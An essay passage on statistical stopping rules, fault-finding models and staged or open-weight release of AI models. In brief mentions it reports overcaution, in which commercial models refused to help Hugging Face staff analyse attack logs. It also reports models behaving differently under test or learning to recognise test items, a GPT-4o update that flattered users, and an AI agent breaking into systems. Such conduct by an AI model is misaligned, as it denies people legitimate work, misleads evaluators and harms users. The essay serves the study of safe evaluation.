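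Testing has the same kind of limit when a model behaves differently under test, since repeating the test doesn't show what the model does elsewhere. The assessment itself could also plausibly be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

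Checking the test may therefore be more useful than running more of it. If the developer deliberately builds ten models with the harm and the test catches all ten, the formula for past successes gives an 11 in 12 chance that it would catch the next one. The remaining 8 percent chance that it would miss the harm is just low enough for about 41,000 clean trials to justify release. But a planted harm may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

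The developer can also reduce the damage the harm would do. At odds of 1 to 99, release is worthwhile if the damage is less than 99 times the benefit, so the developer would have to cut the damage by a little more than a factor of ten. The developer might disable the tools that make the harm possible or keep the model out of medical products, as long as this doesn't remove too much of the benefit. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under draft British guidance from 1991 they could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that had to be safer than that needed a separate protection system.

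## Running the tests and reading results as they arrive

After choosing an outcome, a horizon and a prior, a developer collects results and decides after each batch whether to continue testing. Even with the right stopping boundary, it can decide wrongly, usually by treating the results as more informative than they are.

### The procedure

1. Write the plan before any results arrive. It should name the outcome (such as minutes saved per user per week), the prior, the horizon, the stopping boundary and the days on which the team will look at the data.
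2. Randomize. Testers get the candidate or the current model by lot, and test prompts run in random order. If a benchmark goes from easy to hard, the early scores in an unshuffled test will be too high. AISI's evaluation software can shuffle the tasks, but Pilditch notes that this option is off by default.
3. Update the posterior after each batch.
4. Compare it with the boundary, and stop if it has crossed.
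5. Record the result, the boundary and the reason for stopping, even if the real reason was the launch date.

In the example of the model with 100 million users, the prior from past upgrades is a gain of one minute a week, give or take two, and 10,000 new testers join each week. If the candidate leads by 1.2 minutes in the first week, the posterior mean is (0.36 × 1 + 1.2) / 1.36 = 1.15 minutes, which is 1.11 posterior standard deviations above zero. Chernoff's boundary for waiting users is then about 1.35, so the developer keeps testing. In the second week, the new testers show a lead of 1.9 minutes. The posterior mean rises to 1.47 minutes, or 1.88 standard deviations above zero, and the boundary falls to about 1.13, so the developer releases the candidate and logs both figures.

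A team that has never used a stopping rule can try one first on an old test. AISI suggests this for optstop, its software for ending evaluations early, which logs every stopping decision and the reason for it. The next step is "shadow mode", in which the evaluation runs to the end while the software reports when it would have stopped it. The team lets the software stop a live test only after these two steps.

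### Repeated looks

Repeated looks at the data, which worried Armitage, make false positives more likely. A conventional test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between two equal models if the team looks once. Ten independent looks would produce at least one false positive 40 percent of the time. When data accumulate, each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the true figure is lower, but still nearly 20 percent.

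Klim McPherson, who trained under Armitage, published that figure for doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that he also gave the remedy. Testing at the 1.07 percent level on each of the ten looks brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 percent and raises the required lead from 1.96 standard errors to 2.55. He wanted the protocol to fix the number and timing of the looks, because the correction depends on them.

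Some teams check their results far more often. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* puts the false positive rate at 26.1 percent for a team that tests after every observation. It calls software that stops automatically at the first significant result "a statistical abomination".

Anscombe's approach can far exceed a 5 percent error rate. If the two models are exactly equal, a developer that follows Chernoff's boundary to the end of the horizon will release the candidate more than half the time, because the required lead shrinks to zero. As in Feit and Berman's email tests, that mistake does no harm apart from the trouble of switching, so it adds little to the expected loss, which is what the boundary limits.

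### Why the posterior ignores the stopping rule

Suppose a team stops after *n* batches with results *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. If the true difference is δ, the probability of this happening is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid\delta)\;\times\;P(\text{the rule stops at } n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The second factor doesn't contain δ, because the team decides whether to stop from results it has already seen. The factor is the same for every possible difference, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. The posterior is therefore the same as if the team had planned *n* batches from the start.

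This requires the team to calculate the posterior from all the information it acts on. If a manager ends the test after hearing that another group found a fault, the decision to stop carries information about δ, and the team has to include that fault in the calculation too.

Jeffrey Rouder checked the principle by simulation in 2014. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe 40,000 simulated experiments, half with no effect and half with an effect drawn from the prior. Each ran until the odds reached ten to one either way or until it had 25 observations. Among the experiments that ended at odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, the favored hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that this holds for any stopping rule.

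However, Rouder drew the effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald argue that in practice most Bayesians use default priors, which are chosen for convenience and which they wouldn't bet on. The odds may then not mean what they appear to mean. With some default priors, the result even depends on whether the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance.

Suppose upgrades vary by only half a minute around zero, but the developer uses a flat prior and stops as soon as it calculates a 95 percent chance that the candidate is better. If it stops after one week, the chance that the candidate is worse is 26 percent, not 5 percent. If it stops after five weeks, the chance is 13 percent. A test of fixed length would use the same bad prior, but it would often end on an unremarkable result. A developer that stops at the first impressive result tends to stop when the flat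 prior distorts its conclusion most. It can check for this by counting how many of its 95 percent conclusions from old tests held up.

### Conclusions that hold whenever one stops

Anytime-valid inference gives a guarantee that holds however many times the tester checks the results, and it doesn't need a correct prior. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it through betting. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, case by case, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the skeptic can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever holding $20 is at most 1 in 20. A skeptic who reaches $20 can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level, whenever and for whatever reason the betting stops. The same mathematics applies to Savage's urn, with the odds in place of the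 money.

Statisticians call the skeptic's running total an e-process. They call the corresponding intervals, which hold at every moment of the test, confidence sequences. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks, adding easily obtained predicted scores and choosing the most informative test items.

The guarantee requires a lot of evidence. In the example with 100 million users, suppose the skeptic bets that the true difference is typically about as large as one week's standard error. Rejecting equality at the 5 percent level then requires a lead of about 3.7 standard errors after one week, and never less than 3.0 after that. Chernoff's boundary with a flat prior requires about 1.5 after one week and 0.56 after thirteen. The skeptic's threshold doesn't depend on the horizon, so it doesn't relax as the candidate's useful life runs out. It suits a published claim that one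 model beats another, but as a release rule it would keep users waiting far too long.

It works better for fault-finding, where auditors choose each case based on the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, consider small audits, typically of 10 to 50 cases, in which nobody fixes the cases or their number beforehand. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs on which the system performs below a target. In their experiments, the group had to make up at least 5 percent of all inputs. The auditor bets against whichever group looks weakest so far.

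Suppose the target is 83 percent accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy for a certain group is 63 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If the group's real accuracy is 58 percent, the money grows by about 18 percent per case on average and passes $20 after roughly 18 cases. The auditor can then stop, because the audit has shown that the system has a failure mode.

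A pass is harder to define, since an auditor may find nothing through lack of skill. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor will have converged on a failure mode by the end of a set budget of cases. If the system keeps doing well after that, the auditor must give up this claim and the system passes. They prove that nobody can usefully test this hypothesis before the budget runs out. They also prove that a pass certifies the system, in the long run, only if the auditor is good enough to find any failure mode that exists.

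This condition mattered in their experiments. When they built a weakness in chemistry into a simulated system, auditors who sampled evenly across subjects often passed it. An auditor who learned from each answer did much better. They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, above the 83 percent target, but only 58 percent of the time in its worst category. The auditor who learned from each answer concentrated on the weak categories without knowing in advance which they were.

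Such an audit can't estimate average performance, because the auditor has deliberately looked for hard cases. Its results can reveal a fault that needs fixing, but they can't be used in Anscombe's sum as the candidate's average benefit. Rare and severe harms are also far less common than groups of 5 percent, so testing for them takes far more trials.

### Software that stops evaluations

optstop follows a model's score with a 97 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true score with 97 percent probability according to the posterior. By default it stops when the interval is narrower than five percentage points. It can also stop when the interval has practically ceased to shrink. It applies these checks both to repetitions of a single task and to whole groups of tasks, so it can leave an easy task and go on with a difficult one.

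Pilditch tried it on three kinds of score at three levels of performance, with about 2,000 planned trials in each of the nine settings. It saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials, and 81 percent on average. Stopping early changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. Testing could stop earlier with graded scores than with pass-or-fail ones, because each graded answer gives more information.

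When a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a uniform prior, a model that never succeeds would then need about 350 trials to meet the target instead of about 70. This precaution is sensible for an ability that might appear once in a hundred attempts, but much too weak for a harm that appears once in 10,000. None of the nine settings tested this rule, since even the weakest model succeeded about 5 percent of the time, but Pilditch validated it separately.

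In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use conventional statistics with a correction for planned looks at the results, like McPherson's. They replayed the results of 206 models on a benchmark for systems that read images and text. Stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points either way saved 80 percent of the computing. Stopping when further examples barely improved the precision saved 44 percent.

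They also simulated a team that replaces its current model only if a new one is at least two points better. The test ended once the team could be 95 percent confident of that improvement, or once it looked unlikely, and used 63 percent of the examples on average. In another comparison, their sequential method separated 76 percent of model pairs, against 55 percent for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sequential method could continue through the whole benchmark if necessary.

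*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision to stop directly on costs. People label test images one at a time, starting with those the model is least sure about, and stop when the rate of new faults falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. If a label costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20, they stop when the rate falls below 5 percent. Across several image classifiers, this method found 65 to 84 percent of the faults while labeling 9 to 31 percent of the images.

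The principle is sound, but the software estimates the fault rate from only the last 20 labels. The estimate can fall below 5 percent only if none of the 20 shows a fault, so every threshold between zero and 5 percent gives the same stopping point. Raising the value of a fault from $20 to $100 would not change when testing stops. Shen and colleagues attribute this pattern to sharp drops in the fault rate, but the 20-label window would produce it even without such drops.

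In their main example, the rule also stopped too early. It labeled 2,350 of 10,000 images and found 945 of 1,196 faults, for a net value of $16,552. A slower rule, which stopped only after 50 clean labels in a row, labeled another 940 images and found about 133 more faults. That is about one fault per seven images, nearly three times the break-even rate, and it raised the net value to $18,272. When the images came in random order, AdaStop stopped after about 1 percent of them, because 20 clean labels soon occurred by chance.

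### A precise estimate and a release decision

optstop and the precision rule of Arviv and colleagues stop when an estimate is precise enough. AdaStop stops when another label no longer pays for itself. Anscombe's rule stops when more evidence is no longer worth its cost to everyone affected, including the users who are waiting.

Suppose the developer with 100 million users decides to test until a 97 percent interval for the candidate's weekly benefit is less than two minutes wide. If the standard error is 1.2 minutes after one week and the testers are new each week, this takes seven weeks, whatever the results are.

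If the candidate leads by four minutes after the first week, it should be released under Chernoff's boundary, which requires a lead of only 1.8 minutes. Under the precision rule, testing should continue. During six more weeks of testing, the waiting users would lose about 24 minutes each, or 40 million hours in total, so that an advantage that is hardly in doubt could be measured more exactly.

But suppose the lead after seven weeks is only 0.1 minutes. Under the precision rule, testing would stop because the interval is narrow enough. Under Chernoff's boundary, it would continue because stopping requires a lead of about a third of a minute. Users lose very little by waiting when the models are this close, and the candidate could still turn out to be noticeably better or worse. After allowing for the delay, an eighth week of testing is worth about 0.4 minutes to each user. At 50 cents a minute,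 that comes to $18 million in total, well above the $2 million the week costs to run.

The rule that Arviv and colleagues simulated for replacing a model is closer to a release decision, but it requires the same evidence whether the new model will last ten weeks or two years. A developer can use these tools to save computing on each benchmark and use the saved computing for tests that bear more directly on the release, but still needs a separate boundary for the release.

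### Signs that the results are misleading

Every stopping rule depends on the standard error, which is too small if the team counts families of similar prompts as independent trials. The team can check for this by comparing the families' scores. With 25 prompts per family and a pass rate of 80 percent, chance alone would give the family scores a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the correlation within families is about 0.1, and the true standard error is 1.8 times the reported one. If the differences between two models cluster to the same degree, a reported lead of 2 standard errors is only about 1.1 true standard errors, and the chance that the candidate is worse is 14 percent instead of 2.3 percent. Shuffling spreads each family across the batches, so the team has to regroup the prompts by family before checking.

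optstop does model the nesting of answers within tasks, whereas the method of Arviv and colleagues assumes independent examples. Even so, in one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. If the errors were roughly normal, those intervals were about two thirds as wide as they should have been.

Results can also arrive late. Chick and colleagues study trials in which some patients have been treated but their outcomes are not yet known when recruitment stops. Their example is a trial of drug-coated stents that recruited 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed each for a year, so recruitment ended before any one-year results were available. The longer the delay, the less a sequential design gains over a fixed one. When they applied their sequential policy to the stent data, late results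 overturned the decision at most 3 percent of the time.

In the AI example, suppose outcomes take three weeks to arrive. After four weeks, the developer has one week's results, which show a lead of two minutes, and is waiting for another three weeks' worth. With a flat prior, the late results have a 2.7 percent chance of reversing the lead. Chick and colleagues assume that the decision has to wait for them, but here waiting would lose each user about six minutes and gain about 0.2. This reasoning fails if late outcomes differ in kind from early ones, as they might with a model that flatters people into bad decisions. To check for this, the developer should follow the same testers for several weeks and see whether their lead shrinks.

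A test can produce a precise estimate for the wrong mix of work. Suppose a candidate saves four minutes a week on coding and loses one on writing. A test split evenly between the two shows a gain of 1.5 minutes. If real use is 20 percent coding and 80 percent writing, the gain is zero, and more testing with the same prompts won't reveal this. The team can avoid this error by reporting results for each kind of task and weighting them by actual use. If the candidate's lead changes a lot under plausible weights, the team isn't ready to compare it with a stopping boundary.

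For AI agents, the token limit can matter more than the number of trials. AISI has found that evaluations with fixed budgets systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. A candidate tested this way may look less useful and less dangerous than it is. In his own experiment, Pilditch got low, middling and high scores from the same model on a writing benchmark by raising its output limit from 50 tokens to 500 and then 5,000. optstop ended all three tests early, with a precise estimate of how well the model wrote under each limit.

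A developer should check how runs end. If many hit the token limit with the task unfinished, or the score is still rising as the token budget grows, the developer should give the model more tokens per run before running more trials.

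## Repairing the model during testing and releasing it in stages

Anscombe assumes that the two treatments stay the same throughout the trial and that the doctors never reopen their final choice. Neither assumption usually holds for AI developers. When they find a fault during testing, they repair the model and continue with the repaired version. After release, they can monitor a hosted model, which runs on their own computers, and withdraw it if it does harm. But they can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once other people have downloaded them.

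### When testing also removes faults

Software engineers have worked on the first problem since around 1980. In the model of A. L. Goel and K. Okumoto, a program starts with an expected *a* faults, and testers find each remaining fault at a constant rate *b*. The expected number found by time *t* is

$$m(t) = a\,(1-e^{-bt}).$$

Discoveries slow down because fewer faults are left. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions, which include instant and perfect repair.

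Let *c*₁ be the cost of fixing a fault during testing, *c*₂ the higher cost of fixing it after release, and *c*₃ the cost of a week of testing. If the software is released at time *T* and stays in use until time *t*ₑ, the total expected cost is

$$C(T) = c_1\,m(T) + c_2\,[\,m(t_e)-m(T)\,] + c_3T.$$

At time *T*, testers find faults at a rate of *ab*e^(−*bT*) a week, and each early discovery saves *c*₂ − *c*₁. Testing should stop when the weekly saving has fallen to *c*₃, which gives the Okumoto-Goel release time:

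$$T^* = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{ab\,(c_2-c_1)}{c_3}\right).$$

Suppose a program has 100 faults, testers find each at a rate of 0.1 a week, repairing a fault early saves $50,000, and a week of testing costs $100,000. Then *T*\* is 10 × ln 5, or about 16 weeks. By then the testers have found 80 faults and are finding two more a week, which saves just enough to cover the cost of testing. The 16 weeks of testing and the 20 late repairs add about $2.6 million to the cost, compared with $5 million if the developer releases the program at once and repairs all 100 faults later.

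If *ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁) is no more than *c*₃, the best testing time is zero. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that *c*₃ can include the cost of delay. For a popular AI model, the cost of delay to waiting users would probably make up most of *c*₃.

In the example with 100 million users, a candidate at the release threshold saves each of them 1.7 minutes a week. Suppose a typical fault wastes an average of 0.2 minutes of each user's time per week, and the developer would need four weeks after release to find and repair it. Finding it during testing instead saves 0.8 minutes per user, so a week of testing has to turn up more than two such faults to be worth the delay. If the developer couldn't repair the model after release, each fault would waste five minutes per user over the remaining 25 weeks, and finding one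 every three weeks would be enough.

### When the number of faults is unknown

A developer who knew *a* and *b* could set the release date before the first test. In practice, the number of faults is one of the things the testing reveals. In 1988, S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows published a stopping rule that uses the number found so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note on their paper, gives it in this form. Let *f* be the cost of a day's testing and delay, *c* the saving from an early repair, μ the discovery rate per fault and *K* the number of faults found by time *t*. The developer should stop as soon as

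$$\frac{f}{c}\cdot\frac{e^{\mu t}-1}{\mu} \ge K.$$

The reasoning is the same as before. After time *t*, testers have found a share 1 − e^(−μ*t*) of the faults on average, so about *K*/(e^(μ*t*) − 1) remain. The discovery rate is μ times this number. The developer stops when the rate times *c* is no more than *f*, which leaves about *f*/(*c*μ) faults.

The note applies the rule to simulated data for a program with 1,250 bugs, where an early repair saves a fifth of a testing day. The rule ends testing on day 82, after 989 bugs have been found. The estimate of 261 remaining bugs matches the true number. If an early repair saved a whole day, testing would last about twice as long and leave about 50 bugs.

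In the 16-week example, this rule gives the same release date if the testers have found 80 faults by then. If they have found 120, the program probably started with 150, and they should continue testing until about week 20.

The discovery rate also has to be estimated, and early estimates can be badly wrong. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, replayed a record of 397 faults and refitted the Goel-Okumoto model as the faults came in. Releasing the software the first time the current date passed the estimated *T*\* cost 21 percent more than releasing it on the best date in hindsight. Waiting another 20 refits reduced the excess to about 5 percent, and waiting about 40 almost eliminated it. This is one data set, and the comparison assumes that no faults remained beyond the 397. But the result makes sense,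 because the estimate fluctuates and the current date is likely to pass it first when it is too early.

### Faults that come from repairs

Repairs can also introduce new faults. If each repair creates an average of 0.2 new ones, the number of remaining faults in the 16-week example falls at 8 percent a week instead of 10. The developer should still stop when testers are finding two faults a week, but reaching that point now takes about 20 weeks and 100 repairs. If each repair created one new fault on average, testing would not reduce the number of faults.

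This problem is worse with language models, because training a model to behave differently in one situation can change its behavior in others. Developers usually can't tell which other behaviors the retraining could affect, whereas programmers can often tell which parts of a conventional program a repair could affect.

Old failure reports can mislead too. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) describes an AI system that repairs code in repeated rounds. After one round fixed a program, the system received a failure report from the earlier version as if it were current, and the next revision restored the fault. A team that repairs a model many times should therefore label each failure with the version that produced it.

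### How much testing to repeat

Once the developer has repaired the candidate, the earlier test results describe a different model. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, call the assumption that code stays frozen during testing "common and usually unwarranted". People disagree about how much weight to give the old results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes the strict view that reusing them "would attach evidence to a system that no longer exists". The safety standard IEC 61508 likewise accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions.

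Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but it rarely does. They suggest that the assessor state a probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one, based on how often similar repairs have made things worse. The old version's test record then counts in part towards the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that only an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse (φ = 1) can treat the old tests as if they had been run on it.

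Even with φ at 90 percent, the old record may add little confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is whether summer is no worse than winter. In this example the conditions changed and the car stayed the same, but Salako and colleagues use the same mathematics for a new version of a system.

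A developer can do a simpler version of this calculation for a rare harm. In the earlier worked example, 23,000 clean trials reduced the probability that a one-in-10,000 harm was present from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Suppose the developer then repairs an unrelated fault. The number of new clean trials needed to get back to 0.1 percent depends on the chance that the repair introduced the harm:

| Chance that the repair introduced the harm | New clean trials needed |
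|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,000 |
| 0.5% | 18,000 |
| 1% | 24,000 |

Collecting repairs and retesting once therefore takes fewer trials. If a developer makes five repairs, each with a 0.1 percent chance of introducing the harm, it needs about 35,000 trials if it retests after each repair, but only 18,000 if it makes all five first. The early tests for finding faults can be short and varied. The long test for rare harms should come last, on the version the developer intends to release.

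For the average benefit, the developer can widen the old posterior and use it as the new prior. After one week of testing, the standard error in the AI example is 1.2 minutes. If a repair could plausibly have changed the benefit by half a minute either way (one standard deviation), the new standard deviation is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 minutes, and the old results keep 85 percent of their weight. If the repair could have changed the benefit by two minutes, the old results keep about a quarter of their weight.

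OpenAI's updated GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in the DNA-screening test that the first version had failed. This is good evidence that the model is safer if the requests were new to it, but weaker evidence if the repair used them, because the model may have learned to recognize them without becoming safer in general.

### Continuing the trial after release

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups and can pause or withdraw it between stages. Each stage continues the trial with real users doing real work.

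Even a small stage can measure the average benefit precisely. If the developer gives the candidate to one million randomly chosen users, 1 percent of the total, and compares them with a million others who stay on the current model, the standard error after one week is 0.08 minutes, down from 1.2 minutes in the test with 10,000 people. The random choice is important because if the developer starts with whoever signs up first, or with one country, the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

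Rarer harms take more uses to detect. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. If the harm is present, those uses cause three cases on average. The average is still three for a rarer harm, because the stage is proportionally larger. A full release to 100 million users would cause about 10,000 cases of the once-in-100,000 harm in the first week.

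These figures assume that the developer notices every case. If it notices only one in ten, the stage needs three million uses and causes 30 cases on average. A stage is therefore a reasonable test for a harm that the developer can detect and correct, such as a wrong charge that it can refund. For a harm that kills people, three expected cases are too many, so the evidence has to come from tests that can't hurt anyone.

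Watching for near misses reduces this problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that companies must not wait for several fatal crashes before they act, and that they can gain confidence faster from near misses if these are much more common than accidents. For an AI agent, a near miss might be an attempt to delete a customer's files that a permission check blocks. If there are 50 blocked attempts for every successful one, 6,000 uses give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one blocked attempt, while the expected number of successful deletions is only 0.06.

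### How large each stage should be

Aviation has long introduced new aircraft in stages. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), about a thousand test flights can't show that an aircraft type will be safe over tens of millions of flights, but they can give enough confidence to operate a small fleet for, say, the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, the record supports operating a larger fleet for the next six.

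Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this practice into a calculation. Suppose the developer has a prior confidence *P* that the candidate never causes a certain harm, and the candidate has been through *n* uses without a case. The question is whether it can go through another *kn*. If the harm is present, let *x* be the chance that the first *n* uses would have been clean anyway. The chance of at least one case in the next stage is then

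$$\frac{(1-P)\,x\,(1-x^k)}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

As in the conservative method for rare harms, the developer can avoid guessing the harm's rate by using the worst value of *x*. For *P* = 90 percent and *k* = 3, the worst *x* is a little over 0.6 and the chance of a case is just under 5 percent. So a developer who is 90 percent sure the harm is absent and accepts a 5 percent risk per stage can make each stage three times as large as all the clean use so far.

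The table applies this to a first stage of 100,000 uses, with the 5 percent limit. The last stage is a full week of use by everyone, or a billion conversations. The final column shows how many people a one-in-100,000 harm would affect on average if it were present and the developer reviewed all cases at the end of each stage.

| Size of next stage, relative to clean use so far (*k*) | Prior confidence needed | Stages to reach everyone | Average cases before withdrawal |
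|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 16 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 90% | 8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 93% | 5 | 4.7 |

Very small steps add little benefit. Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 1 doubles the number of stages and prevents less than one case on average. If each stage lasts a week, users in the eighth stage wait seven weeks and lose about 12 minutes each at the release threshold. One-day stages would cut this loss to under two minutes, but they are safe only if the harm shows up within a day.

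Staging reduces the number of people a harm affects before the developer withdraws the model, but it does little to reduce the chance that the harm ever occurs. If the developer is 90 percent sure that the harm is absent, there may still be a 10 percent chance that someone will suffer it during the rollout.

The calculation is based on the number of uses, not on time, so a developer who plans by the calendar can easily expand too fast. Bishop and colleagues show that if a fleet's past driving gives enough confidence for five times as much future driving, a fleet that grows at a constant rate will do that much in only about one and a half times as long as it has already been in service. The method also assumes that later use resembles earlier use. This is doubtful when the first stage consists of software companies and the last includes children or people in distress, so each stage should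 include some of the groups that the next one will add.

### Staged releases in 2025 and 2026

The A/B tests that OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o were in effect a first stage. They failed to stop the release of a model that flattered people too much, because they measured engagement and immediate approval. OpenAI reversed the update within days of the full release. Monitoring worked better in June 2025, when automated checks picked up an increase in content flags from a new version of o4-mini and OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week. Both times, OpenAI could go back quickly because it still had the old version running on its own computers.

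In 2026, security became a common reason for staging. After Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 for what it called a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). The US government had asked for the limit. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", with the next step depending on how the preview went. Such partners are well placed to find security problems, but their experience is a poor guide to how the model will behave with ordinary users.

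In the same month, the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 three days after its full release (Pritchard, 2026, *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*). Any company that had already moved its products to the model would have needed another one to fall back on, so developers should keep the old model available during a staged release.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has done. Deleted files stay deleted, and people may already have acted on bad advice. A developer who relies on being able to withdraw a model should therefore account for both the harm a mistake does before withdrawal and any part of it that lasts afterwards.

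### Weights that other people have downloaded

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. They can publish a repaired version, but copies of the old one will stay in use, and some people will prefer them because of the fault. In the Okumoto-Goel formula, this raises the saving from repairing a fault during testing instead of after release. If that saving rises from $50,000 to $500,000 in the 16-week example, the best testing time increases to 39 weeks.

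More testing helps only if the tests can detect the harm. In the example with the one-in-10,000 harm, suppose permanent copies would make the total damage 50 times as great. The break-even number of clean trials rises from 23,000 to about 62,000, which is still easy to run automatically. But if there is even a 1 percent chance that the test can't detect the harm, no number of clean trials can justify releasing the weights. The odds that the model causes the harm would have to fall by a factor of about 500, and a clean record can't lower them by more than a factor of 100.

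One argument for publishing weights anyway is that withholding them may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies a model that could help both groups, for instance by finding weaknesses in software. Well-funded attackers may steal a similar model or get one from a foreign company, while a small hospital or a volunteer software project may have no other source. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting the model gives attackers an advantage in access.

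A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. The defenders get a head start only if they have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. Suppose defenders deploy protections at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the private window lasts for time τ. The probability density that defenders deploy at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute then is e^(−λ*t*). Adding up the product over the window gives

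$$P(\text{head start}) = \int_0^\tau \mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5 a year) and attackers need just over a year (λ = 0.95 a year). A three-month window gives defenders a 42 percent chance of a head start, a one-year window 70 percent, and an unlimited window 72 percent.

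Commey also gives a case in which defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then has an 11 percent chance of success, and a longer window barely helps, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. If defenders worked twice as fast, the chance would be 20 percent. Spending on testing and installing software patches would therefore help more than publishing later.

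### Which kind of release is best

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. For each, Commey considers the benefits of access, the harm from both skilled and casual attackers, and a one-time loss because weights can't be recalled. Safeguards still deter many casual attackers, although skilled attackers can remove them.

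Each policy is best under some of the assumptions tested. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones.

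The conditions under which each option does best are more informative than the overall shares. Controlled access does best when casual misuse would be severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes. It is the best option in 2.5 percent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 percent in the highest. The benefits of access and the size of rare losses affect the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed does, so showing that attackers will soon have a similar model isn't enough to justify publishing the weights.

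There is little data to put into the model. Commey cites an AISI finding from July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But that lag doesn't show how soon a particular attacker can put a substitute to use. An incident the same month shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its staff tried to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Those models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job with an open-weight model on its own computers. Commey doesn't use this single case to estimate how often such refusals happen.

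Commey's model also leaves out learning, the main subject of Anscombe's. The developer sets a release date at the start and keeps to it whatever happens during the window. In practice, the selected users might discover a harm that should cancel publication. Waiting is therefore worth more than the model implies, especially when the developer knows little about the harm at the start.

Developers can learn this way by hosting a model before they publish its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. A popular model can pass 300,000 uses within hours, so 11 days are enough to reveal many rare harms, though not those that take months to develop. Developers also can't learn from hosted use what people will do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in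 August 2025, it tested for this by retraining the model as an attacker might.

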